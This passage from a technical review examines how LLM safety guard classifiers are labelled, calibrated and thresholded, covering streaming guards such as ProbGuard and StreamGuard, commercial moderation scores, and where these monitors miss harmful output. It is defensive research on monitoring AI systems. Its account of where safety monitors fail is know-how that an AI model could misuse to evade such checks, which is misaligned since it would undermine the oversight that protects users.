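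BingoGuard's results have a similar weakness. Its test responses come from the same pool of human-checked rewrites that Yin and colleagues used to train its generators, which probably explains part of its lead over GPT-4o in grading severity. A more convincing test would be to run FlexGuard on BingoGuard's human-graded responses and measure how well its scores rank the responses to each prompt. The severity levels wouldn't have to match, as long as both rubrics rank the responses in the same order.

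### What commercial services report

Commercial moderation services differ in whether they report severity, probability or both.

| Service | Probability or confidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | Score from 0 to 1 per category | None |
| Google's Gemini API for developers | Four levels | None used for blocking |
| Google's cloud platform | Score from 0 to 1 and four levels | Score from 0 to 1 and four levels |
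| Microsoft's content filters | None described | Four levels |

OpenAI's categories do give some indication of severity. "Violence" and "violence/graphic" are separate, as are "harassment" and "harassment/threatening". The war film frame that scored 0.86 for violence scored 0.38 for graphic violence. Each pair works like Perspective's scores for toxicity and severe toxicity, and has the same limits.

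On its cloud platform, Google converts probability and severity scores to levels using different boundaries for each. In its sample outputs, a probability of 0.23 is negligible, while a severity of 0.28 is low and one of 0.31 is medium. In one sample, a developer tells the model to be as mean as possible and asks for disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The response gets a harassment probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31, and both count as medium.

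According to the current guide, both scores count by default, but Google's *SafetySetting* reference page, part of documentation the company no longer updates, lists probability alone as the default. Developers can avoid the ambiguity by setting the method explicitly.

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety grades hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. Developers who call the service directly can get a finer severity score from 0 to 7, according to *Azure Content Safety*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation. An older Microsoft service, Content Moderator, used yes-or-no classification, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*.

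A developer chooses the lowest severity level that the Microsoft filter should flag. "Low" is the most restrictive setting, because it flags everything from low severity upwards, and "High" is the least restrictive, but Microsoft's table labels them the other way round. What the filter flags depends just as much on how the levels are defined. For violence, the high level covers mainly terrorism and organised attacks. Microsoft's example of medium severity is advice to shoot a stranger in another city with a silenced gun, which a filter set to "High" would let through.

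## The risk that an unfinished response becomes harmful

Chatbots usually display a response while the language model is still writing it. If a classifier waits for the finished text, the application must either delay the whole response or risk letting the user read harmful text before it is scored. A streaming classifier instead scores the response after every token, and the application stops the response when the score reaches a threshold. But the training data usually have a label only for the whole response, not for the partial responses, called prefixes, that the classifier has to score.

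Developers can copy the final label to every prefix, label each prefix by whether it already contains harm, or estimate each prefix's outcome risk. The table gives invented targets for a response to the earlier question about a locked car. The response ended with instructions for defeating the lock.

| Response so far | Copied final label | Already harmful? | Outcome risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The quickest way in without a key is to" | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
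| The same, plus a list of tools | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The same, plus the instructions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Copying the final label

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the predecessor of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gives every prefix the label of the full response and sums the log losses over all prefixes. Under this loss, the ideal score for a prefix is the share of training responses with that beginning that are harmful. The classifier therefore learns the risk that an unfinished response becomes harmful in the training data, which may differ from the risk in deployment. Suppose half of the training responses that begin "First, you will need" are harmful because the developer collected harmful responses on purpose, so the ideal score is 0.5. If only 2% of the deployed model's responses with this opening turn out harmful, that score is 25 times too high.

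Copied labels are also noisy. A long prefix usually appears only once, so its label depends on the one ending that the model happened to write. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka et al., 2026) points out that even "I" and "The" are labeled unsafe whenever they open an unsafe response. A 1,000-token response supplies 1,000 training targets, but they all come from one observed ending.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* also objects to the 0.5 because the shared opening is harmless in itself. This makes 0.5 wrong as a judgment of the text so far, though not as an estimate of the risk that the response becomes harmful. The paper's linear probes weight the loss at each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's logit averaged over the last 16 tokens. A harmless opening with a logit of −4 then counts about 3,000 times less than a harmful passage with a logit of 4, so the probe can give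 the opening a low score even though its copied label is 1. In a harmless response, the highest-scoring passage gets most of the weight, so false alarms are penalized heavily.

Probes trained with both the weighting and the averaging stopped more attacks than probes trained with either one alone. But the weights depend on the score, so the loss is no longer proper. A deployer can set a threshold on the resulting score but shouldn't read it as a probability.

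### Labelling where the harm begins

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 29,000 prompt–response pairs with harm labels for sentences and words. A language model labelled the sentences. In each harmful sentence, nouns, verbs and adjectives counted as harmful and the other words as benign. By these labels, only 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words in harmful responses to harmful prompts were harmful.

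They also tested a 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on whole responses by having it judge every prefix. It caught 98% of harmful responses but also flagged 37% of benign ones, probably because every prefix was another chance for a false alarm. Their streaming classifier of the same size, SCM, was trained on both word and response labels. It caught 97% of harmful responses and flagged 2% of benign ones. Across model sizes, SCM needed to see only 18% of a response's tokens on average.

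These results are probably optimistic. Li and colleagues kept only responses whose sentence labels agreed with the response label, which removed a third of the data and presumably many of the hard cases. They applied the same filter to the test set.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, learns from a single boundary in each harmful response. To find it, the Qwen team had several language models continue each prefix. If a full-response guard classified at least 85% of the continuations as unsafe or controversial (Qwen3Guard's middle verdict), a larger model then classified the prefix alone. The boundary is the last token of the first prefix that this model also classified as unsafe. Earlier tokens are labeled safe, and the boundary token and all later ones get the response's label. The procedure therefore estimates the risk that a prefix will lead to a harmful response but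 discards the estimate. Before the boundary, a prefix with 80% unsafe continuations gets the same label as one with none.

Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response after two unsafe tokens in a row. Its F1 is about two points below that of the version that reads whole responses, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. In nearly 86% of 813 harmful responses, its first flag fell in the sentence where annotators judged that the harm began. However, Kavumba and colleagues note that in 91% of these responses, that sentence was the first one. A guard that judged only the prompt and flagged the first words of the response could therefore do just as well.

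In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) trained a streaming guard on labels that marked where harm begins, but only 2.2% of the unsafe responses had any safe text before the harm. They tested it on 332 pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe throughout and one that turned harmful partway. The guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. On the harmful responses, the median first flag came 40 tokens before the harm.

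To correct this, Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 more responses, pairing safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, and averaged its weights with the original's. Average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, compared with 81.0 for the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model. The lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream may be inflated, because they designed the new training data partly around the first guard's mistakes on the same benchmarks.

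F1 on whole responses is also a poor measure of timing. In an earlier round of this work, the corrected copy alone detected 72.6% of harm that began partway through a response, compared with 47.6% for the averaged model, even though the copy's F1 was 4.7 points lower.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) argues that labels for single tokens are expensive and subjective because whether a word is harmful often depends on distant context. The Qwen team found that annotators agreed poorly on tokens, so it had them mark sentences for its timing test. *SentGuard* (2026) also trains on sentence labels. Its guard checks each new sentence before the user sees it, and the application displays only sentences that pass. An application could run a whole-response guard such as ResponseGuard in the same way. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) keeps the final label and adds labels at randomly sampled positions, using a second model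 to locate where the harm starts. If that model can't find the start, the sampled positions count as safe, so the classifier learns to flag such responses only at the end.

### Finishing the response many times

An accurate outcome risk would be useful for streaming because its meaning doesn't depend on how often the classifier checks the response. If the score is the true probability of a harmful ending given everything written so far, and the application stops a response when the score first reaches 0.8, then at least 80% of the stopped responses would have ended up harmful. If 1% of all responses would end up harmful without stopping, the application stops at most 1.25% of all responses.

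Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on such a target in *ProbGuard*. They give a harmful prompt to a language model and let it write between 5 and 15 tokens. From that point, the same model finishes the response 16 times, with random sampling and up to 512 more tokens each time. A separate judge model marks each finished response as safe (0) or unsafe (1). The training target is the unsafe share:

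$$\tilde C = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{n=1}^{16} J(R_n)$$

where R₁ to R₁₆ are the finished responses and J is the judge's verdict. If 5 of the 16 are unsafe, the target is 0.3125. ProbGuard trains on this fraction with the same log loss as a classifier that learns from the share of annotators who chose "harmful". The continuations are needed only for training. In use, ProbGuard reads the prompt and, for each token written so far, the probabilities of the 50 most likely candidates.

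### The error from 16 samples

Sixteen continuations can produce only 17 different targets, in steps of 1/16. If the true risk is p, the standard error of the target is √(p(1 − p)/16), as with repeated votes. It is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.125, and falls to 0.075 at p = 0.1. When the risk is small, the target is often 0. For example, a prefix with a risk of 2% gets 16 safe endings about 72% of the time. As with annotators' shares, the network has to average out this noise.

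Huang and colleagues measured the error in their targets by comparing them with targets from 128 continuations. With 16 continuations, the root-mean-square difference was 0.071, and 3.6% of prefixes crossed the line between safe and unsafe. With 8, the figures were 0.101 and 5.6%, and with 32 they were 0.046 and 2.8%.

These differences fit an average p(1 − p) of about 0.09. Even a classifier that predicted every true risk exactly would therefore have a Brier score of about 0.09/16, or 0.006, when scored against targets estimated from 16 samples each. ProbGuard's Brier score in the same setting was 0.014. Subtracting the 0.006 from sampling noise leaves about 0.008, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.09 in the estimated risk.

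### How much better is ProbGuard?

The main test uses three language models and three sets of prompts, and assesses each response after its first ten tokens. The table shows Brier scores, averaged over the prompt sets, for ProbGuard and the two streaming classifiers it is compared with. The last two columns are averages over all nine combinations of model and prompt set.

| Classifier | Qwen3-8B writing | Llama 3 8B writing | Gemma 2 9B writing | Average Brier score | Average ECE |
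|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.162 | 0.223 | 0.040 | 0.142 | 13.1% |
| SCM | 0.194 | 0.214 | 0.060 | 0.156 | 13.6% |
| ProbGuard | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 3.7% |

ProbGuard reduces the Brier score by 79.6% and ECE by 71.9% compared with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which Huang and colleagues treat as the best baseline. They describe ProbGuard as the best calibrated in all nine settings, but another classifier, ShieldHead, had a slightly lower ECE in one of them (9.4% versus 9.9%).

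Much of this advantage comes from testing ProbGuard on its own training target, the share of sampled continuations that are unsafe. The baselines were trained for other tasks. Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained to detect whether the text so far has become unsafe, and after ten tokens it often hasn't, even when most continuations would be harmful. Others, such as Llama Guard 3, were trained to classify finished responses. These baselines' large errors show that their scores don't measure the risk that a response will end up harmful, but they may still do well at the tasks they were trained for.

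One of the paper's experiments supports this reading. A version of ProbGuard with the same training target, but which read ordinary tokens instead of the 50 candidate probabilities, had a Brier score of 0.016 for Qwen3-8B on one prompt set. The full version scored 0.014 and Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 0.115, so the target accounts for nearly all of the improvement in that setting. The candidate probabilities helped more when Llama 3 generated the responses, where the full version scored 0.023 and the token version scored 0.029. A fairer comparison would include other classifiers trained on sampled continuations, or baselines whose scores had been recalibrated to the unsafe share.

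The test also can't detect the judge's mistakes, because the same kind of verdict supplies the training and test targets. Measured against one dataset's labels, the judge called 94.4% of unsafe responses and 5.8% of safe ones unsafe. If these rates hold for every prefix, a true risk of p produces an average target of

$$0.944p+0.058(1-p)=0.058+0.886p$$

A prefix that can only end safely gets an average target of 0.058, and one that can only end harmfully gets 0.944. A classifier that correctly outputs 0 and 1 for these prefixes therefore looks slightly wrong, while one that learns the averages looks perfectly calibrated. This bias is far too small to explain the gap to the baselines, but it matters to anyone who reads a score of 0.06 as a 6% risk. The choice of judge can matter much more. On the same dataset, GPT-5 classified 41.4% of the responses labelled safe as unsafe.

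The evidence for ProbGuard is also limited to the first 20 tokens of a response. Reading more of those tokens hardly helped, with the Brier score falling only from 0.017 after 5 tokens to 0.016 after 20. The prompt may therefore provide most of the information, and testing a version that reads only the prompt would show how much. The results don't show whether the score would rise in time if a response turned harmful after several paragraphs. Because ProbGuard was trained only on harmful prompts, a deployer would also need to check its scores on ordinary requests.

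Huang and colleagues also tested six kinds of attack designed to make Qwen3-8B produce harmful responses. On average, 0.75% of attacks succeeded when ProbGuard judged the first ten tokens, compared with 2.42% for Llama Guard 3 and 9.42% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. They chose each threshold by F1 score on separate data and don't report false-positive rates for this test, so part of the difference could come from stricter thresholds.

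### The risk depends on the writer

The outcome risk of a prefix can depend on which language model completes it. After "Here is an overview of", a cautious model may write a general explanation, while a model without safety training may give full instructions. This probably explains the low errors for Gemma 2 in the table. If Gemma refused most of the prompts, a classifier would have low error if it gave low scores to nearly everything.

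Kavumba and colleagues show how the choice of model that writes the continuations affects the trained classifier. Their classifier, StreamGuard, also learns from 16 continuations per prefix, but four different models write four each. The next table compares training on continuations from all four models with training on continuations from only one. "On time" means that the classifier flagged a harmful response by the end of the sentence where the harm begins, and is measured on the same 813 responses as before. The false-positive rate is measured on harmless responses that resemble harmful ones.

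| Classifier | On time | Missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, four writers | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| StreamGuard, Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, strict mode | 89.9% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard did better than Qwen3Guard-Stream without more false alarms when four models were used as writers. It was on time less often when Qwen2.5 was the only writer. The two classifiers also differ in base model and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting outcomes. Any flag before the harm also counts as on time, which favours a classifier that predicts harm over one that detects it only once it appears.

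Using several models to write the continuations makes the target less dependent on any one of them, but the score is then an average risk across those models. A developer who wants the risk for one particular chatbot has to sample continuations from that chatbot, and should sample again after an update that changes how often it refuses. ProbGuard generates up to 8,192 tokens for each target. In StreamGuard, sampling at only about every eighth token worked about as well as sampling more densely, so developers can probably avoid much of this computation on long responses.

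## Correcting scores after training

A developer can often correct overconfident scores without retraining the classifier, by passing them through a simple function fitted to labelled inputs that the classifier didn't train on. This takes almost no computation, and a deployer can do the same with somebody else's guard model if its scores are available.

### The standard corrections

Most corrections work on the logit difference d, which is ln(s/(1 − s)) for a score s. The sigmoid function σ turns d back into a score.

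| Correction | Corrected score | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(d/T) | Labelled inputs, perhaps 100 |
| Platt scaling | σ(ad + b) | Labelled inputs, somewhat more |
| Isotonic regression | A non-decreasing step function of s | Labelled inputs, preferably thousands |
| Contextual calibration | σ(d − d₀), where d₀ is the logit difference for a blank input | None |
| Batch calibration | σ(d − m), where m is the average score of a batch, converted to a logit difference | Unlabelled inputs |

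A temperature T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves every score away from 0.5. Developers usually choose the T that minimizes log loss on the labelled inputs. In Platt scaling, the slope a has the same effect as 1/T, and the intercept b raises or lowers all the scores.

Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts the inputs by score and merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring group has a smaller harmful share. Suppose 60% of inputs scored around 0.7 are harmful, but only 50% of an equally large group scored around 0.8. The method pools the two groups and gives both a score of 0.55. Because it assumes so little, it needs many labelled inputs. If 100 labelled inputs end up in ten groups of ten, the harmful share in a group can have a standard error of 0.16.

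### A worked example

In the example from the first section, a classifier gave 60 inputs a score of 0.95, and 80% of them were harmful. It gave the other 40 a score of 0.10, and 10% of them were harmful. These scores correspond to logit differences of 2.94 and −2.20.

Lowering the score of 0.95 to 0.80 requires a logit difference of 1.39, and therefore a temperature of 2.12. But the same temperature changes the logit difference of −2.20 to −1.03, which raises the correct score of 0.10 to 0.26, so ECE falls only from 9% to 6.5%. Log loss is lowest at an intermediate temperature of 1.66, which gives scores of 0.85 and 0.21 and an ECE of 7.7%.

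Temperature scaling does poorly here because the classifier is overconfident only when it answers "unsafe". Platt scaling can adjust the two sides differently. With a slope of 0.70 and an intercept of −0.67, the logit differences become 1.39 and −2.21, which give the correct scores of 0.80 and 0.10. Isotonic regression gives the same two values, but these data don't determine its output for an input that scores 0.6. Platt scaling would give that input about 0.4.

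The input at 0.6 would therefore change from unsafe to safe at a threshold of 0.5, as would any other input originally scored between 0.5 and 0.72. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) prove in *Guarding the Meaning* that temperature scaling never changes a verdict at 0.5, because dividing a logit difference by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

### Corrections that need no labels

Contextual calibration runs the guard on an input without content, such as a single space, and treats any difference between the two answers' probabilities as bias. Batch calibration treats the guard's average score on a batch of real inputs as bias. Each method shifts every logit difference by a constant, so neither can fix a classifier that is overconfident in both directions. Neither helps much in the example, where the average score is 0.61. Batch calibration changes 0.95 to 0.92 and 0.10 to 0.07, which leaves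 ECE at 8.8%.

Their assumptions are also doubtful. A guard should classify a blank input as safe, and Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard assigns "safe" a probability of 99.5% in this case. Contextual calibration treats this correct answer as bias and adds 5.3 to every logit difference, which raises a score of 0.01 to 0.67.

If an input's score equals the batch average, batch calibration always corrects it to 0.5. That may be reasonable if about half the batch is harmful. In live traffic with an average score of 0.02, it would raise every score of 0.02 to 0.5. An input's corrected score also depends on which other inputs are in the batch.

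### What a correction can't change

Temperature scaling, contextual calibration, batch calibration on a single batch, and Platt scaling with a positive slope are strictly increasing functions of the score, so they don't change the order of the inputs. AUPRC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate therefore stay the same. A deployer who sets the threshold by counting false alarms on labelled data will flag the same inputs with or without the correction. The correction matters when somebody reads the score as a probability or compares scores from different classifiers.

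Isotonic regression can make the ranking worse by creating ties. Suppose the 50 highest-scoring labelled inputs are all harmful except the top one. The method gives all 50 a corrected score of 0.98, along with any new input whose original score falls in their range. No threshold on the corrected score can separate these inputs, even if their original scores differ. A deployer can avoid this by ranking on the original score and using the corrected one only as a probability. Developers should also apply corrections to stored logit differences, because a score rounded to 1 has no finite logit.

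Fitting a separate correction for each harm category can change the overall ranking. If a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of harm for insults but 60% for questions about chemicals, separate corrections will rank insults with that score above chemical questions with the same score. This can improve recall at a fixed false-positive rate, but it requires labelled data for each category.

None of these corrections turns a label probability into a measure of severity. If a trivial insult and a recipe for nerve gas get the same score, they also get the same corrected score.

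### The first broad measurement

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets in 2024. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Most guards were overconfident. The table shows the average ECE of some guards with each correction.

| Guard and task | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
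| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% | 23.7% |
| WildGuard, responses | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% | 14.6% |

The gains were small. On prompts, contextual calibration was the best correction for four of six guards, but it never reduced average ECE by more than 2.9 points. On responses, it made seven of nine guards worse, while temperature scaling improved eight of the nine by 0.5 to 3.3 points. The exception was MD-Judge, which wasn't overconfident to begin with.

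The temperatures might have worked better if they had been fitted on more suitable data. Liu and colleagues fitted them on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests use similar language, and applied them to all the other datasets. On WildGuardMix's test prompts, Llama Guard 3's ECE was 20.5% without temperature scaling, 20.4% with the XSTest temperature, and 16.4% with a temperature fitted on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found on multiple-choice questions that a poorly matched temperature can make calibration worse.

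The averages for the two label-free methods depend heavily on the choice of datasets, because two of the seven prompt sets contain only harmful prompts. On those two, contextual calibration reduced WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% and 6.3% to 0.2% and 0.1% by pushing every score towards "unsafe". On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where 31% of prompts are harmful, contextual calibration raised ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%. Batch calibration instead raised WildGuard's ECE on the two sets with only harmful prompts, to 25.2% and 30.6%, because it treated a correct tendency to answer "unsafe" as bias.

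Contextual calibration did help Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix prompts, where ECE fell from 20.5% to 15.0%. The guard missed 34.9% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.4% of safe ones, so about 22% of its "safe" verdicts were wrong, compared with 8% of its "unsafe" verdicts. Shifting its scores towards "unsafe" is the right kind of correction for this imbalance. Platt scaling could be used to estimate the size of the shift from labels, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

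### Later measurements

Pinneri and Louizos fitted temperatures to three families of guards and tested them on BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled responses. ECE fell from 25.6% to 17.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and from 48.4% to 38.5% for ShieldGemma 9B. Both fitted temperatures were 5.0, the highest value allowed, so a higher one might have worked better. IBM's Granite Guardian hardly needed correction. The ECE of the 8-billion-parameter version stayed at 8.7% with a temperature of 0.96, and the 2-billion-parameter version got slightly worse.

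They also fine-tuned the guards to give paraphrases of the same response similar scores. For Llama Guard 3 8B, this reduced ECE to 18.2%, about as much as temperature scaling did, and using both reduced it to 11.8%. The fine-tuning needs no human labels, but fitting the temperature does.

Several of the guards that Liu and colleagues tested now have successors. Meta has released Llama Guard 4, and NVIDIA, which made the Aegis guards, has released NemoGuard. Lek and colleagues compared some newer and older guards in 2026 but did not correct their scores.

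| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8% | 0.108 | 0.35 |

The newer models are not better calibrated than Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard. LLaDA-Guard and ResponseGuard, which have other designs, were better calibrated, though ResponseGuard was tested on different data.

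We can't conclude from these better figures that calibration has improved since 2024, because the two papers report different ECEs for the same guards on the same datasets. For Llama Guard 3 on XSTest, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 13.9%, while Lek and colleagues report 7.7%. On ToxicChat, the figures are 14.5% and 7.7%. The two teams may have used different prompt templates or read the verdict probability differently. Either way, deployers should measure ECE in their own setup instead of relying on published values.

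*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, about half of them harmful. All six models were overconfident, with ECEs from 12.6% to 36.8%. Fitting one temperature per model on half of the items reduced ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so a search that stops at 5.0 would miss some of them. These reductions are much larger than those of Liu and colleagues, probably in part because Hu fitted and tested each temperature on the same mixture of data.

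Four dedicated guards were better calibrated than these models before any correction. Their ECE averaged 13%, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models, on benchmarks that don't overlap with the guards' documented training data.

### What ECE leaves out

A classifier with a low ECE can still misclassify many items. In Hu's ranking of five models, OLMo 2 had the lowest ECE, at 12.7%, but missed 54% of harmful items. Llama 3.1 made the opposite error and flagged 85% of harmless items. Temperature scaling leaves both error rates unchanged at a threshold of 0.5.

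Raising the temperature far enough can reduce ECE by removing all the information from the scores. ShieldGemma 2B classified only 47.8% of BeaverTails correctly. A very high temperature would push all its scores almost to 0.5 and lower its ECE from 48.4% to about 2%. Reporting log loss as well would reveal the problem, because it would be about 0.69, the same as for a classifier that always outputs 0.5.

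Log loss also reveals extreme mistakes that ECE can miss. Llama Guard 4 has a lower ECE than Qwen3Guard, but its log loss of 1.69 is more than three times Qwen3Guard's and much worse than assigning 0.5 to every example. It must be giving some correct labels a probability very close to zero. A fitted temperature would probably help a lot.

ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups the scores. Suppose 50 inputs score 0.91 and all are harmful, while another 50 score 0.99 and 90% are harmful. With ten groups of equal width, all 100 inputs fall into the same group, where the average score and the harmful share are both 0.95, so ECE is zero. With twenty groups, the two sets of inputs fall into different groups and ECE is 9%. This matters especially for guards because so many of their scores are above 0.9. Groups with equal numbers of inputs divide that crowded range more finely. Hu computed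 ECE with both kinds of groups, and the results differed by at most 0.3 points, so the choice may matter little on a large, mixed dataset.

Small datasets inflate ECE because chance differences between score and observed frequency count as errors. If a perfectly calibrated classifier spread 50 inputs evenly over confidences of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, its expected ECE would be about 10%. Liu and colleagues report separate ECEs for responses from ten language models, with only 33 to 69 responses per model. For Llama Guard 3, these ECEs range from 17.1% to 36.5%, and some of that variation is probably noise.

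An evaluation should report ECE with a confidence interval and the grouping method, alongside log loss or the Brier score, recall and the false-positive rate. If people will review the doubtful cases, it should also report how well low confidence identifies mistakes. Hu measures this by the error rate that remains after removing the least confident half of the verdicts. For Gemma 2, the error rate falls from 17.3% to 8.4%. For OLMo 2, it is still 24.7% after the removal, although OLMo 2 has the lower ECE. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) averages this error rate over all shares of verdicts kept, and lower is better.

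Hu also computes ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama 3.1's was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, which shows that its errors are mainly on harmless items. Bringing both figures to zero isn't a good goal, though, because even perfectly calibrated scores can have a high ECE within each group. In the worked example, the corrected scores of 0.80 and 0.10 are perfectly calibrated overall, but ECE is 25% on the harmful inputs alone and 28% on the safe ones. For instance, all the harmful inputs at 0.80 have correct verdicts, so on those inputs alone a confidence of 0.80 looks too low.

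### Calibration when annotators disagree

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that ECE is misleading when the labels are majority votes. Suppose 70% of people would call each comment in a dataset harmful. A classifier that scores every comment 0.7 matches that share exactly. But every majority label is "harmful", so the classifier is correct 100% of the time with 70% confidence, and its ECE is 30%. To bring its ECE to zero, it would have to score every comment 1, as if everyone agreed that the comments were harmful.

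They tested this on ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. An "oracle" that predicted the exact shares of human answers had an ECE of 25%, which is worse than an ordinary trained classifier's 14%. Temperature scaling reduced the classifier's ECE to 3%, but its average distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

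The problem comes more from the majority label than from ECE itself. If the score is meant to be the probability that a majority would say "harmful", majority votes are the right test. If it is meant to be the probability that one annotator would say so, the evaluator can compare it with a randomly chosen annotator's answer, and the oracle is then calibrated. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) measure ECE this way in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, averaging over 100 random draws per input.

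They show that the choice of labels also matters for fitting the correction. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 51 annotations each, the best temperature was 2.03 for majority votes and 3.18 for the share of annotators choosing each label. Measured against individual annotators, ECE was 4.3% with the temperature fitted to votes and 1.5% with the one fitted to shares. In a simulation, a temperature fitted to majority votes reduced ECE against those votes from 3.3% to 1.1%, so a developer who checked only the votes would think the correction had worked, but it raised ECE against individual annotators from 6.3% to 9.6%.

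Fitting to individual judgments doesn't require many annotators per input. One randomly chosen judgment per photograph worked as well as all 51, which agrees with what Bisharat and colleagues found for Instagram comments. Dataset builders should therefore keep the individual judgments, even if they train on the vote.

If only majority votes are available, Tao and colleagues suggest softening them before fitting the temperature. They compute the average probability that the model gives to answers other than the majority's. If this is 0.2 and there are two possible answers, the target for the majority's answer becomes 0.9 instead of 1. Across eight tests, this reduced ECE against individual annotators by 9% to 77% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. But the method only estimates how much people disagree, using the model's uncertainty and errors, so it can soften the scores too much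 or too little.

Measuring how close each corrected score is to the share of annotators who labeled the input harmful still requires several annotations per input. For yes-or-no labels, the distance that Baan and colleagues use is the absolute difference between the score and that share. With only one annotator per input, it becomes the absolute difference between the score and the label, which isn't a proper scoring rule. The squared difference is therefore safer when annotators are few.

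## Choosing a threshold

Many guards come with a default threshold of 0.5. A deployer can instead choose one based on how bad each kind of error is, on validation data (labelled inputs set aside for tuning), or on a limit for one kind of error. The score must have different properties for each method to work.

| Method | What the deployer supplies | What the score needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rule | The cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Calibration |
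| Best F1 | Validation data with a realistic share of harmful inputs | Good ranking |
| False-positive budget | A limit, such as 1%, and a set of safe inputs | Good ranking, few ties |
| Conformal risk control | A limit on the harm let through, and labelled cases | Good ranking, few ties |
| Two thresholds with human review | The cost or capacity of review | Middling values for doubtful inputs |

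### Weighing the costs of errors

Suppose an input has a probability p of being harmful. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP, where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm. Allowing it has an expected cost of p·c_FN, where c_FN is the cost of a miss. Flagging is at least as cheap when

$$p \ge \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if both errors are equally bad. With the nine-to-one ratio, a deployer who uses 0.5 allows an input with p = 0.4. The expected loss from allowing it is equivalent to 3.6 false alarms, compared with 0.6 from flagging it.

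The rule works only if the score is a calibrated probability. Suppose training has doubled every logit of a calibrated classifier. An input with a true probability of 0.25 should have a logit of −1.10, but it gets −2.20, which is a score of 0.1. A threshold of 0.1 on these scores therefore allows inputs with true probabilities between 0.10 and 0.25, which the deployer wanted to flag. The correct threshold on these scores would be 0.012.

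Severity affects the threshold by determining how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A deployer might decide that missing an insult is as bad as a false alarm, while missing a recipe for nerve gas is 999 times as bad. The thresholds are then 0.5 for insults and 0.001 for chemical weapons. Thresholds as low as 0.001 are hard to trust, because checking whether one in a thousand inputs with scores in that range is really harmful takes thousands of labelled examples.

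### Maximising F1

Deployers who can't quantify how bad each kind of error is often try many thresholds on validation data and keep the one with the highest F1. Ding and colleagues did this for each of FlexBench's three policies. If the scores are calibrated, the best threshold is half the highest achievable F1. F1 is twice the number of harmful inputs flagged, divided by the number of inputs flagged plus the total number of harmful inputs. Flagging one more input that has probability p of being harmful adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. A calibrated classifier with a best F1 of 0.8 should therefore have a threshold of 0.4, and none should have a threshold above 0.5, because F1 can't exceed 1.

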